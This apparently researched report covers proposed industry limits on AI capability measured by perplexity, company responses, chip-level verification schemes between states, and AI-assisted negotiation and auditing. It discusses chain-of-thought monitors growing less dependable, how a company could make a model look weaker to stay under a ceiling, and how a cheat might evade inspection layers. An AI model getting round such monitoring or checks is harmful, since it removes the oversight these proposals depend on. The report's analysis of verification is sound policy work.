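On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to development and measure it partly by perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text. He reported it as a logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. If a model gave three successive fragments probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity would be 0.77. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between slightly more than two equally likely fragments each time.

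OpenAI normally keeps such figures secret, but Pachocki published them for its models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on company code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The second column below assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, productive use of written reasoning |
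| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities that he expects but can't specify |

Companies would commit to staying within the limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which have become less dependable with newer models. He worries that as early as 2027, AI systems could make discoveries about pretraining faster than monitoring can improve. A limit on computing power would not prevent this, because such discoveries let a company train a better model on the same chips. The improvement should show up in the model's perplexity however the company achieved it.

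Eight days later OpenAI's leaders set out a broader version. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A shared limit is meant to remove the fear of pausing while rivals continue.

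Much is still missing from both versions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The later post ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor models, but Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the post names neither a checker nor a penalty.

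#### Whether perplexity is the right measure

Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare across companies, which use different training and test data. A model that had seen less code like OpenAI's would score worse on this test even if it knew more biology. Companies also use different programs, called tokenisers, to cut text into fragments. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If one tokeniser makes 250 fragments and the other makes 200, the log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the length of the passage instead of the number of fragments gives both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested a measure of this kind for future comparisons.

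The more serious objection is that much progress happens after pretraining. Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have restrained little of OpenAI's progress in those years. The proposal's "other measurements" would have to capture progress made after pretraining, and Pachocki has not specified them.

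He adds that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the rest. The same change in score would remove a larger share of the remaining avoidable error as models approached the floor, so companies could not space successive limits equally.

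The graph may also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Outsiders cannot settle these questions because the test uses OpenAI's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

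A ceiling would also give a company near the limit a reason to make its model look worse, where companies usually want to exaggerate. If the company reduced every probability the model gave to the correct fragment by 10%, the log-perplexity would rise by about 0.105, and a model at 0.76 would look like one at 0.87. The company could still give customers the unaltered model. An auditor would therefore have to test the real weights on text the company had not seen. Current methods can easily do this if the auditor has access, so a claim about perplexity is much easier to audit than a claim that a model has no hidden aim. The auditor would still need evidence that the company had no better model elsewhere.

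#### How other companies have responded

Microsoft replied within a day. IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reports that Suleyman endorsed OpenAI's transparency and published a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test, with its permission, and uses the same tokeniser. Suleyman calls this access a special case. He promised to keep sharing progress on a common test, which is a real change in behaviour but a much smaller commitment than accepting a ceiling.

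The other large developers have been more reserved. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta called for urgent work on safety, alignment and security over the same few days, but this was not an endorsement of a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative. He thinks securities law may explain why Anthropic has not published its own scores, since it has just sold shares to the public and is in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December.

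Amodei's proposals of 30 November would supply the checker and the penalty that OpenAI left out. According to マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a government body or licensed third parties would have to test and audit frontier models. The authorities could stop training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or did not meet the safety standard for its level of capability. Companies would have to assess risks when they began training a model, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. These measures depend on legislation that does not yet exist.

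Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new run begin. That is mostly right, although METR's staff inside the company might be able to confirm the start from computing records. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Investors therefore have reason to believe there is some delay without an audit, but they cannot check its length.

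Companies that agree on a limit also risk being sued for it. In September, four consumers filed an antitrust suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The case may fail, but companies have good reason to want legal permission before they commit to a limit. So far, two companies have published comparable scores, and no company has publicly accepted a numerical limit.

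### Verification between states

No court could enforce such a ceiling on states, so proposals for international agreements combine several kinds of inspection. The most detailed proposal of 2025 is probably *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues), from the research organisation RAND. It describes six largely independent layers for checking how a country uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers.

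Layers are valuable because a cheat has to evade all of them. If each of six layers had only a 30% chance of detecting a forbidden training run, and their failures were independent, at least one would detect it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). But if one corrupt data-centre manager could disable three layers, at least one of the other three would detect the run only about 66% of the time. Layers that rely on people are useful here, since an engineer can still report what she knows even if a chip has a secret flaw.

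Checking a declared training run takes more than measuring electricity or counting chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a method that later work has developed:

1. Chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold.
2. The developer declares its training runs and keeps the data, settings and intermediate weights from each.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and match their fingerprints to the declared runs.
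4. They repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the declared procedure leads from one set of weights to the next.

Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If every chip used in the run holds evidence of it, a random sample of 60 registered chips would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. The sample could not include unregistered chips, so inspectors would also need sales records, customs data and intelligence about undeclared sites.

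The claims differ in how much of the model the inspectors need to see.

| Claim | Main evidence | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The country has declared its large data centres | Satellite images, power supply, chip sales | None |
| No run exceeded the computing limit | Chip records and monitoring devices | Little or none |
| The declared training produced this model | Fingerprints and repeated stretches of training | Weights and data, in a secure facility |
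| The model lacks a specified dangerous ability | Tests, including further training | Extensive |
| The model has no hidden aim | Behaviour, reasoning and internals | Extensive, and still inconclusive |

An agreement limited to the first two claims would be the easiest to inspect, but better training methods could gradually make it ineffective, for the reason Pachocki gives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, therefore proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit certain kinds of AI research as well as the scale of training. Inspectors would find the limits on research much harder to check, because a small team can test an idea on far fewer chips than it takes to train a frontier model. Nobody has yet shown that auditors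 can reach AVERI's "treaty-grade" level of assurance.

The United States and China have not yet started choosing inspectors. In November 2024 they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they provided no way to verify that humans do. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel but wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. Those controls could complicate verification, because a country that obtains chips illegally has a strong reason to keep them off any register.

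An incident channel may still be useful. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese network from an American data centre, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But the channel would carry only each government's own account, and neither could use it to inspect the other's chips or models. Neither country has agreed to a limit on development that inspectors could check.

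### AI tools for negotiation and monitoring

AI might make such agreements easier to negotiate and check. In 2026, researchers published design sketches for what they call defense-favoured coordination technology, tools that help people cooperate while giving would-be abusers as little help as possible.

In one sketch of automated negotiation, each party gives its priorities to an AI delegate, and the delegates communicate through a neutral mediating system. They bring a proposal back to the people they represent, or consult them earlier if a decision needs human judgement. The delegates could consider far more combinations of terms than human negotiators have time for, and might find that one company cares most about the date of a limit and the other about its exceptions.

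Faster negotiation does not remove the incentive to misrepresent what a deal is worth. Suppose a seller and a buyer each privately value an item somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. They would gain from trading half the time. If each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's price is higher, the seller has reason to overstate the item's value and the buyer to understate it. In the best-known equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 0.25 above the seller's. They therefore trade about 28% of the time and miss about 16% of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in cases like this, no voluntary scheme can capture all the gains without an outside subsidy.

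Their theorem assumes that nobody can verify what the parties say about their values. The second sketch, confidential monitoring, could weaken that assumption if the values depended on facts in a company's records. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads all the relevant data of the party under inspection, asks for anything that seems missing, and sends both parties the same report. The operators then delete the data from the auditor's servers. A human auditor could do the same job but would still remember the data afterwards.

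The designers expect the most useful versions to need very high reliability. The AI agents that read transcripts for METR's Hugging Face investigation were not that reliable. The parties would also need reasons to trust the hardware. If many negotiators and auditors run on the same model, a bias in it would affect every agreement in the same direction. This would be especially awkward for two AI companies, since neither is likely to accept an auditor built by the other.

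These are still only designs and have not yet changed how companies or states behave. The authors warn that confidential coordination could also help price-fixers, crime rings and people plotting coups. They still expect some versions to do more good than harm, partly because better coordination would also help the rest of society resist such groups. But they say this depends heavily on the design. One protection they suggest is to make the tools transparent enough for people to search for abuse, which is hard to combine with the secrecy that makes the tools attractive. A competition authority could at least see the questions the parties gave their auditor, though not the answers.
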